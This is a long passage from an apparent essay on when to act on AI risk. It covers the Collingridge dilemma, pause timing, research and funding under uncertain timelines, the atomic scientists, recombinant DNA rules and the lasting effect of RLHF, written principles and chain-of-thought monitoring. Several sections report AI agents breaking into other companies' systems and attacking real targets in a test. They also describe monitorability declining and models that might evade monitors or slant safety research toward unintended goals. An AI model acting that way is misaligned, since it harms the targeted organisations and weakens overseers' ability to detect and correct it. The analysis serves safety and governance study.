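Ord's nearsightedness corresponds to one half of the Collingridge dilemma, that people know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes the other half from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." By then, firms have invested in the technology, other technologies depend on it, and many people have reasons to defend it.

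Waiting therefore helps people see what to change about a technology but makes it harder to change. How quickly each happens varies between technologies. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as early or late. They also object that the dilemma treats control as something politicians impose from outside, although researchers help to shape a technology too. This matters for AI because developers see what a model can do before the public does, while it is still easy to change, so the dilemma is much worse for a parliament than for them.

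The record of regulation is better than the dilemma suggests. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds three kinds of risk that societies have managed fairly well. The first came from new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways, such as a new industrial process that polluted. The second came from technologies such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators couldn't calculate the risks exactly but had few enough facilities to build in several layers of protection. The third came from scientific research, where the risks were even harder to assess but public funding bodies had strong control over the work. In the 1970s, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory rules.

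Societies struggled more with newly discovered ways of causing harm, such as widely used chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and with risks that depended on how people chose to use a technology. Parson also lists AI among the technologies that are hard to regulate because their boundaries are vague.

These types are a reason to treat AI's dangers separately. A criminal who uses AI to break into a computer causes a familiar kind of harm, so regulators can use familiar defences. An AI system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend is a new kind of danger, so early rules about it are more likely to be wrong. But training frontier models resembles the research cases in one useful way, because only a few organisations do it and it needs large facilities.

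To manage the dilemma, Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options available, making decisions that people can later correct, and choosing systems that still work reasonably well if those decisions turn out wrong. Parson similarly proposes early controls that regulators can tighten, loosen or redirect as they learn. Parson acknowledges that adjustable rules are less democratic because they shift power from elected legislators to technical experts. They also help only if someone adjusts them, and firms that benefit from the current version will resist.

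### Whether slowing down in 2023 made sense

An open letter in March 2023 asked AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense then because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, was like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei supports slowing AI progress in 2026 because he thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

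This is nearsightedness applied to a pause, and it is plausible for technical work. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also expects alignment research to become more relevant as advanced AI approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. However, its calculation assumes that each year of research reduces the risk from AI by about one percentage point, from a guessed starting point of 50%, so a year gained in 2023 is worth as much as one gained in 2026. Amodei evidently thinks the value of a year has risen steeply. Neither view is based on a measurement, and Amodei has an interest in the answer because Anthropic kept building models in 2023.

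Amodei also needs to explain when waiting should end. Researchers will presumably learn more from the models of 2028 than from those of 2026, so the same reasoning could always justify waiting a little longer. Waiting is worthwhile only while what people learn outweighs the control they lose. Amodei cites the recent acceleration and the models' attacks on real targets during a test as reasons to act now. These are reasonable grounds, but they also mean that much of the time for a slow response has gone.

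Institutions take time to build, however much researchers could learn from more advanced models. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, warns that better information security could take years to build, and that even decades might not be enough for alignment research. An international agreement also needs trained inspectors, methods of verification and some trust between governments. Some of this work, such as learning how to count chips, doesn't require an advanced model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require a negotiated deal. If so, diplomats could have made good use of the years after 2023, even if alignment researchers could not.

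But this is mainly a reason to prepare early. Governments could have trained inspectors in 2023 while companies continued training models. An extra month helps a treaty negotiator about equally in 2023 and 2026, but it helps an alignment researcher more in 2026. If governments could have arranged a pause equally easily in either year, a pause in 2026 would have been better.

It is hard to say whether a pause would have been as easy to achieve in 2023 as in 2026. Suppose a pause in 2026 would do three times as much good as one in 2023 but was only a quarter as likely to happen. The later attempt would then have only three quarters (3 × ¼) of the earlier one's expected value. Collingridge's account suggests that control became harder, and the largest companies' investment has grown about fivefold since 2023. However, the will to slow down has also grown. In 2026 over a thousand employees of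 frontier companies asked for help with coordination, and the head of one of those companies now argues for it. An early pause might have set a useful precedent, or it might have made people more sceptical of the next request when nothing visibly went wrong.

In a working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a formal case for slowing AI development late. Under many assumptions, the best strategy in his models is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This result depends on counting only the interests of people who already exist. Most of them will die of ageing or disease unless technology changes that, so they would lose a lot from a long delay. Someone who also cares about future generations has more reason to accept a longer delay.

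### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. Project A yields 1 unit of benefit within six months, while project B yields 4 units but needs five years. (The figures are invented.) If advanced AI arrives in two years, only A finishes in time. Otherwise both do. If p is the probability of the two-year timeline,

value of A = 1

value of B = 4(1 − p)

Suppose a researcher must choose between project A, which will finish before AI arrives and is worth 1, and a slower project B, which is worth 4 if it finishes before AI arrives and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that AI arrives within two years, too soon for B to finish, then B has an expected value of 4(1 − p), and A is better if p is above 0.75. A researcher who thinks AI will probably arrive within two years, with p at 60%, should therefore still choose B, which has an expected value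 of 1.6. The threshold depends on how much more B would achieve than A if it finished in time.

| Benefit of the slow project compared with the quick one | The quick project is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 20% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 4 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 90% |

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) applies the same reasoning to the decision whether to write a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real impact, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. By "transformative" he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. The book therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have, so by the table's first row it only has to be worth 1.25 times as much as the best quick alternative.

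After writing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Toby Ord thought there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, and that people who work on AI risk probably undervalue projects that need five years or more. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it is still the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first.

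Ord's probability comes from a very broad forecast, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years. He thinks most people should have a broad forecast because well-informed experts disagree and many are themselves uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Most listeners would have missed this uncertainty if he had given only a single year.

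Ord wrote before METR found that research at Anthropic had accelerated, so his estimate of one in five may now be too low. If the figure were 60%, the book would keep only 40% of its value and would have to start out worth 2.5 times as much as the quick alternative to match it. His examples of slow projects are also all successes, and people who spent a decade on fields that never grew would be harder to find. He cites Giving What We Can, a charity pledge he co-founded in 2009 that now has more than 10,000 members, and the research field of AI governance, which hardly existed ten years ago.

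The deadline in the example is also too late if the point of no return comes before AI arrives. In that case, p should be the probability of missing that earlier point.

Some slow projects can avoid most of this problem by producing something useful along the way. Suppose project B trains researchers, and the first of them achieve 1 unit of benefit within two years. B is then worth 4(1 − p) + p, which is more than 1 unless the two-year timeline is certain. When timelines are uncertain, a new institute that publishes usable tests in its first year is a better bet than one that spends five years on a complete theory.

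### Why a group should do both

A single researcher may have to choose one kind of project, but a funder can support both. Splitting the money makes sense only if returns diminish. If every extra dollar did as much good as the last, the funder should put everything into the better kind. Suppose instead that spending four times as much on either kind only doubles its benefit. With A and B as before, the funder should give quick projects about 9% of the money if p is 20%, half of it if p is 75%, and 86% if p is 90%. Small changes in the forecast then shift the split gradually instead of moving all the money from one kind to the other.

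Ord recommends this approach to everyone who works on AI risk. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more in case AI arrives soon. He thinks people who already specialise in AI risk may be preparing too little for a later arrival, and may even be betting on an early one, though he admits that it is hard to see everything they do.

Ord also rejects two ways officials might use the uncertainty. One is to pick whichever date suits them because the experts can't rule it out, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait for the experts to agree. He expects the uncertainty to last until AI is already changing the world, when only hurried and blunt responses will be possible.

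The short-term and long-term parts of the portfolio should also differ in content. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the same president and much the same companies will probably be in charge, so it makes sense to tailor plans to them. By 2035, export controls may have helped China build its own chip industry, today's leading companies may have failed, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want. Work aimed at 2035 should therefore depend less on the people now in charge. Its supporters also need to avoid predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic has happened by then.

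### Whether short timelines offer more leverage

So far, a unit of benefit has counted the same whenever AI arrives. Many people think that a researcher can achieve more if it arrives soon, and others think the opposite. Let L be the value of project A if AI arrives in two years, divided by its value if AI arrives later. A is then better than B if

p > 3 ÷ (3 + L)

If L is 1, the threshold is still 75%. It falls to 50% if L is 3, meaning that work in a short timeline is worth three times as much, and rises to 90% if L is 1/3. If the probability of a short timeline is 20%, A is better only if L is more than 12.

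Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives the main reason to expect a high L. If AI arrives late, many more people will have worked on making it safe, so one extra person adds little. If it arrives soon, only the people working now can help. They also have a clearer idea of what to do. Cotton-Barratt compares safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at the following 50 years ("later"):

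value of soon ÷ value of later = (probability of soon ÷ probability of later) × (relevance of soon work ÷ relevance of later work) × (total resources for later ÷ total resources for soon)

The last factor comes from assuming that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 researchers to 100 then helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so an extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. With median estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the calculation is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. By this estimate, work on the soon case is about three times as valuable, although those colleagues thought that case much less likely.

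That calculation assumes that work today doesn't attract more work later. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that both fields grow exponentially and that making a field 1% larger today keeps it 1% larger permanently. The benefit then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work, not on when AI arrives. Work on the soon case is now 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, times as valuable as work on the later case, so work on the later case is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models and takes them as weak support for more work on the soon case. The models are also consistent with Ord's view that direct research suits short timelines and growth suits long ones.

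The inputs were guesses by five to eight people, and they differed widely. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If AI before 2035 is now as likely as AI in the 50 years after it, and the other medians stay the same, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3. Both then favour the case where AI arrives soon, though more people now work on that case, which would lower the first figure.

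Those who expect a low L doubt that a small effort achieves anything. If preparation takes as long as *We're not ready* warns, a few extra researchers can't make the world ready in two years. The chance of success then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. On a standard logistic curve where 10 units of preparation give an even chance of success, going from 5 units to 6 raises the chance by about one percentage point, while going from 10 to 11 raises it by 23. If short timelines leave the world at 5 units and long ones bring it to 10, an extra unit does about 20 times as much good in the long case.

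The disagreement about leverage therefore depends partly on the shape of this curve, which nobody knows and which may differ between tasks. A company that adds a simple safeguard to an unprotected model benefits at once, but a half-built inspection system may be useless because a state could cheat wherever inspections are missing.

### How fast to spend

Funders face the same choice between spending money now and investing it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who tries to maximise the chance that advanced AI turns out well. The funder's capital earns a return. Spending it adds to a stock of research or a stock of influence over developers, which together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, and it is uncertain when advanced AI will arrive.

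Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. The highest rate applied if AI was likely to arrive around 2030 and was hard to make safe. If the median arrival date was 2040 and the difficulty was medium, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 12%.

In the model, influence loses value much faster than research. Cook and Corlouer assume that half of any influence disappears within about 2.8 years, because the developers a funder knows may fall behind or new ones may appear. They also assume that influence gets more expensive as others compete for it, until it costs 50 times what it did in 2015. This favours buying influence shortly before it is needed, but before it becomes too expensive. In some versions, the funder should act as if AI will arrive early even when it probably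 won't, because influence is available only now. It is rarer that a funder who expects AI soon should save for a late arrival. That requires success soon to be very unlikely and a few more decades of preparation to raise the chance of success steeply.

The results depend on about 40 inputs, which Cook estimated. He says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more than that. The model leaves out research that other people would do anyway, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also leaves out the possibility that spending could delay advanced AI, so a funder who believes a slowdown is achievable would need a different model.

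Cook and Corlouer's model also treats capital as growing smoothly, which leaves out the risk of sudden losses. They counted about $32 billion behind the effective altruism movement, the source of most of this funding. More than half of that sum was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the month after they published. Funders who save for a later opportunity risk losing the money before it comes, which is a further reason to spend early.

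### The atomic scientists in 1939 and 1945

Physicists tried to influence the atomic bomb before anyone knew whether it would work, and again shortly before it was first used. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, took part both times.

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction, and therefore a bomb, might be possible. Early in 1939 Szilard asked colleagues abroad and in the United States to keep their neutron measurements from Germany. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published in March, and the Americans then published too. In April the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released. Within days, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about nuclear explosives.

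The physicists had more success in 1940, when Europe was at war. An American committee began reviewing papers on uranium before journals printed them. Szilard's collaborator Enrico Fermi held back measurements showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. In early 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite wouldn't work. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies later sabotaged.

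In June 1945, the Franck Report urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. It was signed by a seven-member committee at the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard. But a government committee had already recommended an attack without warning. Days after the report, that committee's four scientific advisers wrote that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

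The early effort seems to have changed more, as Collingridge would predict. In 1940 the physicists gave up little by keeping their results secret, and they controlled their own papers. By June 1945 the government had spent about $2 billion on the bomb, and the decision whether to use it belonged to the president.

The requests of 1940 and 1945 differed in more than timing. In 1940 the physicists wanted to keep information from an enemy, which suited their governments, whereas in 1945 they asked their own government to give up a military advantage. That government might have refused an equally unwelcome request in 1940. Contrary to the overall comparison, the later of the two early attempts did better. The 1939 attempt largely failed, but by 1940 the war had made the danger real to people who had thought it far-fetched.

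How much the secrecy achieved is also uncertain. German scientists, too, knew that impurities could spoil graphite, and officials may have rejected purified graphite because of its cost. The German project had far less money than the American one and might have failed anyway.

Szilard's most consequential early act was probably helping to write the August 1939 letter in which Einstein told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. The letter helped to start the American programme. Szilard had a large effect because he acted early, but he had to guess how far Germany had progressed.

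The Franck Report came too late to change how the United States used its first atomic bombs, but the scientists of 1945 still had time to influence who would control later ones. After the war, many of them campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in controlling atomic energy. In 1946, Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead.

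## What early technical safety research changed

The fourth premise is that early work lasts. This can now be tested against about ten years of results from technical AI safety research. A method supports the premise if developers adopted it, still use it, and wouldn't have found it just as soon without the safety researchers.

### Training from human feedback

Commercial AI assistants learn partly from people's judgements of their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its modern form comes from safety research. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a program scores them. Nobody knows how to write a program that accurately scores a task like scrambling an egg, and a system trained with an approximate one may score well by doing things nobody wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a paper from OpenAI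 and DeepMind, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this difficulty to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, and proposed learning the scores from people.

Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and chose the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices:

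probability that a person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If the reward model scores A one point higher than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, rising to 88% for a two-point difference. The system then trained on the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

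OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to language models, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 was trained to imitate, and then ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT was less than a hundredth of the size. Training the full-size version took under 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which brought AI assistants to the general public.

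### Whether RLHF sped up the race

The main objection to this research is that it contributed to ChatGPT's success. Sterri and Skjelbred write in *Automation and Its Discontents* that RLHF and similar techniques have arguably been crucial in making AI reliable enough to sell. If so, safety researchers helped start the commercial race that many of them now want to slow down. Sterri and Skjelbred also discuss an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that safety work can backfire by preventing small accidents that might persuade the public to ban dangerous research.

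Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended it soon after ChatGPT's release in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions and seen how they fail. He also thinks RLHF had a small commercial effect, because imitating good answers works nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as AI became more profitable. In his view, holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up more abruptly. He guesses that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

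A critic replied in the comments that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic estimated that this was only 2 to 5% of the year's total, so he and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release would make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and the critic guessed eight to 16. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. For comparison, the time horizon doubles about every 16 weeks at METR's latest rate.

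These are guesses, and they depend on whether OpenAI could have built a similar product without RLHF. Christiano cites comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained only on good examples and the other with RLHF, which showed a real but modest difference. The critic cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for its hostile replies and which Microsoft had apparently trained without RLHF. That would suggest the alternatives were not good enough to sell, but the claim about Bing's training is an outsider's guess. Another commenter adds that a model's average test score reveals little about how it will behave when users try to provoke it, which is what a large company worries about. Contractors preferred the full-size InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. But InstructGPT had learned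 from both good examples and feedback, so these results don't show how much the feedback contributed.

It is equally hard to say how soon someone else would have developed RLHF. In their 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on learning from human ratings and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers by Akrour and others. Their contribution was to make it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks. Christiano expects that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would otherwise have done this or something equally good. The critic answers that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other developer with a comparable system was Anthropic, which had many of the same people. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with human feedback in 2022, but Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first language-model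 team for this work, had moved to DeepMind and helped build it. So there is no independent developer to compare with.

The evidence shows that safety researchers were the first to make RLHF practical and that companies adopted it widely, but not whether it did more good than harm. If companies would have developed RLHF two years later anyway, the early researchers are responsible for two years of both its benefits and its commercial effects. Their defenders therefore can't credit them with all the benefits and dismiss the harm as inevitable.

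The benefit of the head start depended on what safety researchers did with it. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work didn't go well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, to become interesting with much smaller models, but he was off by a factor of about 100. This is an example of what Ord calls nearsightedness. Christiano considers this misjudgment the most convincing argument that the early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile studied methods that suited small models.

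### Training on written principles

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a small group. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and that OpenAI's researchers shaped the results by writing the contractors' instructions. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, which gives written principles to the model rather than instructions to contractors.

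In the first stage of the method, the model answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer using a principle from a short list, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and Anthropic trains the reward model on its choices. People still judged how helpful the answers were, but they no longer had to label the harmful ones. This was cheaper and spared contractors from reading large amounts of disturbing text. It also made the standard public, as a list of principles anyone can read instead of tens of thousands of individual rankings that nobody could read and summarise.

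Anthropic used the method for its Claude models, and written principles have since become longer and more common. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority, in 2024 and revised it several times in 2025. It has also trained models to reason about its written safety rules before they answer. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it asks for. (These documents are addressed to the model, whereas a safety framework commits the company to safeguards.)

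Companies would probably have started training on written principles within a year or two without Anthropic. OpenAI already had written instructions for its contractors, and giving them to a model was a fairly small step once models could understand them. Three months before Anthropic's paper, DeepMind had published a list of rules for its chatbot Sparrow, though people judged whether Sparrow had broken them. The cost of human labels would also have encouraged other companies to train on written principles. Anthropic's work may have had more influence on how much companies publish, but customers and regulators also give companies a reason to publish, because they want to know what a model is supposed to do.

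The practice of training models on written principles has continued, although little of the 2022 list survives in the 2026 constitution. The early work could therefore have a lasting influence without the first version being right. But a developer can keep training on principles that its models don't reliably follow. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had published documents setting out such principles before their models broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

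### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers introduced this to make models more capable. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that the first results to convince him that training models to reason this way would scale came in mid-2023. Safety researchers then saw that the chain of thought could also help detect misbehavior. A model that plans to misbehave may write down the plan, and a second model can read the text and raise an alarm. This works best on difficult tasks because, as *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, the model then needs the written steps to reach an answer.

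In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called on developers to protect the opportunity to monitor models' chains of thought. Researchers from government, universities and rival companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, wrote it together. They included the three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed. The paper acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and might stop working, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

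Developers have partly adopted these recommendations. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions for successful monitoring. The model must need the written reasoning, and the text must be readable and reflect the computation that produced the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and catch it better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading companies reports on all five, but each condition is covered by at least one of them. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the 2025 paper's request for reporting into a filing to the EU's AI Office.

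Developers would have read their models' reasoning without encouragement, if only to find bugs. It is less obvious that they would have published how well outsiders can monitor it, since that earns them nothing and can bring bad publicity. Safety researchers therefore probably made more difference to this reporting than to RLHF or written principles, although nobody has measured this.

But monitoring is getting harder. In March 2026, OpenAI published a reassuring finding, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In September it released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with its earlier models. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The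 study measured monitorability only indirectly, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reached a similar conclusion in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it warned of such a decline in May.

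Ordinary progress seems to cause part of the decline in monitorability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that as developers improve basic training, models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Keeping models reliant on written reasoning might then mean giving up some capability. Davies and Bearman point out that a company may hesitate to do this unless its competitors do too. OpenAI's disclosure about Astra drew a lot of criticism, but OpenAI released the model anyway. So far, developers have kept reporting on monitorability even as it has declined.

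The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to be easier to monitor, including those whose monitorability has already declined. The paper does not establish how well the gains survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

### What makes early work last

The three cases differ in how easily others can copy the work, whether it improves the product, and whether it still applies when developers change how they build models.

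| | Cost of copying | Effect on the product | Dependence on how models work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Low; under 2% of GPT-3's training compute for InstructGPT | Customers prefer the answers | Low, as long as people can judge the answers |
| Written principles | Low; anyone can read the published texts | More predictable behaviour and fewer human labels | Low, since a developer can give the text to any capable model |
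| Monitoring visible reasoning | Low at present, but keeping the reasoning necessary may cost capability | Useful for finding faults, but little direct benefit to customers | High |

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax", and warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. They removed most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the RLHF training. In a race, a company whose safety methods greatly weaken its models falls behind, so competition tends to favor the methods that weaken them least.

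Early safety work is short-lived when it depends on a feature of AI that nobody has a strong commercial reason to keep. Visible reasoning was useful to safety researchers by luck, since developers had added it, and could drop it, for reasons unrelated to safety. Work can also stop being useful when models become too capable for it. RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which will get harder as models take on work that few people understand. Christiano and others always expected this, and saw RLHF partly as a component of later methods in which AI helps people judge answers, a role that doesn't require it to work forever.

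Unfortunately, the features that make work last also make it replaceable. If a method is cheap and improves the product, companies have good reasons to develop it themselves. The early researcher's contribution can be written roughly as

expected years gained = chance of adoption × years until others would have done it

The expected gain from developing a safety method early can be estimated by multiplying its chance of adoption by the number of years before others would have developed it, or by the number of years it will work if that is shorter. To use invented figures, suppose method A has a 90% chance of adoption, but a company would have developed it a year later anyway. It gains 0.9 years. Suppose method B has only a 30% chance because it brings no profit, and nobody else would develop it for ten years. If it works for five years before models change, it gains 1.5 years, but if it works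 for only two, it gains 0.6. Researchers who want their work to matter therefore have to consider which useful work companies would neglect and how long it will stay useful, as well as what companies are likely to adopt.

### If AI does the safety research

All these estimates assume that people do the research. If AI systems soon do most of it, even durable early work may be worth little, because AI could repeat it quickly. In Forethought's scenario, 1% of a company's automated labour could redo in about six weeks the research its former staff did in a year. A result from 2026 would then matter mainly if people needed it before research was automated.

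The usual reply is that people must be able to check the research before they rely on it. An AI system might make mistakes, or it might have goals its developers didn't intend and produce safety research that serves those goals. Suppose AI produces 100 safety results a month and people can check ten. If the AI became ten times as productive, people could still safely use only ten, whereas doubling their capacity to check would let them use twenty. AI can help with the checking, but then people need a reason to trust the AI that checks.

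In some fields, checking work is much easier than doing it. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour even if they can't demonstrate it, and readers can often follow a proof they couldn't have found. Safety research is harder to check when it concerns situations that haven't happened yet. If an AI system proposes a method for controlling much more capable successors, people can test it on today's models, but they can't be sure it will work on those successors.

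The evidence from 2026 supports parts of both positions. Pachocki writes that reasoning models can now carry out research projects, and Anthropic's figures for Claude support this. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists AI safety research among the high-stakes settings where people may use AI agents. AI is therefore already taking over some of the work. But the models' failure at METR's test-design task suggests that AI is still weak at deciding what safety researchers should investigate.

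The evidence on checking is more worrying. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI believes its monitoring of visible reasoning would probably have caught the agents that broke into other companies in July 2026, but the monitor wasn't running. As models become harder to monitor, people will also find it harder to tell how an AI doing research reached its conclusions, just as they start to depend on those conclusions more.

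Automating research changes which early human work is most valuable more than it reduces the value of that work overall. Well-defined experiments can often wait, but better ways of checking AI's work become more valuable as AI does more of it. Christiano counts practical experience among the benefits of RLHF research, because people learned how to turn a theoretical proposal into a working system. That experience would help them judge proposals from AI systems doing research, and if automation comes quickly, there won't be time to train more people afterwards.

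## Whether early rules, commitments and norms survive competition

A rule lasts only as long as people follow it, whereas a safety method still works after its inventors leave the field. The companies and governments that made the first AI rules can abandon them, so the premise that early work lasts needs to be tested separately for governance.

People who expect early rules to last usually appeal to path dependence, in which early choices constrain later ones because changing course becomes harder. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, which survived because typists had learned it and manufacturers built for those typists. A law can become entrenched in a similar way as firms set up procedures to comply with it, inspectors learn to enforce it, and legislators elsewhere copy it to save themselves work. A mediocre rule from 2023 might then shape AI policy for decades.

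The opposite prediction is that competition wears early rules away. A company that falls behind because of a rule has a reason to drop it, reinterpret it or lobby against it. Each prediction could be right about different rules, since a rule survives, roughly, while

cost of obeying the rule < cost of changing it

Path dependence makes a rule harder to change over time, but racing also makes it harder to obey, because a month's delay hurts a company more when its rivals are close. A company can change a voluntary promise with a board decision, though it may get some bad press. The European Union needed seven months to postpone part of its AI Act, even though its institutions broadly agreed.

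### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The usual laboratory bacterium was related to one that lives in the human gut, and nobody knew whether altered bacteria could escape and spread.

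The pause held for seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. The riskier an experiment seemed, the better sealed the lab had to be, and researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The conference kept a few experiments off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines for the institutions it supported.

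NIH began loosening the guidelines within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Tests had shown that the weakened bacteria were less dangerous than people had feared, and no accident had occurred. The guidelines still apply after half a century, as does the requirement that each institution have a biosafety committee, but most of the original restrictions are gone.

Recombinant DNA research was easier to restrain than AI for several reasons. Most of the laboratories depended on public money that NIH could withdraw, and there were no products to sell yet. Biologists could name the worrying experiments in advance and carry on with the rest of their work, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. The weakened bacteria also gave researchers an easy way to resume.

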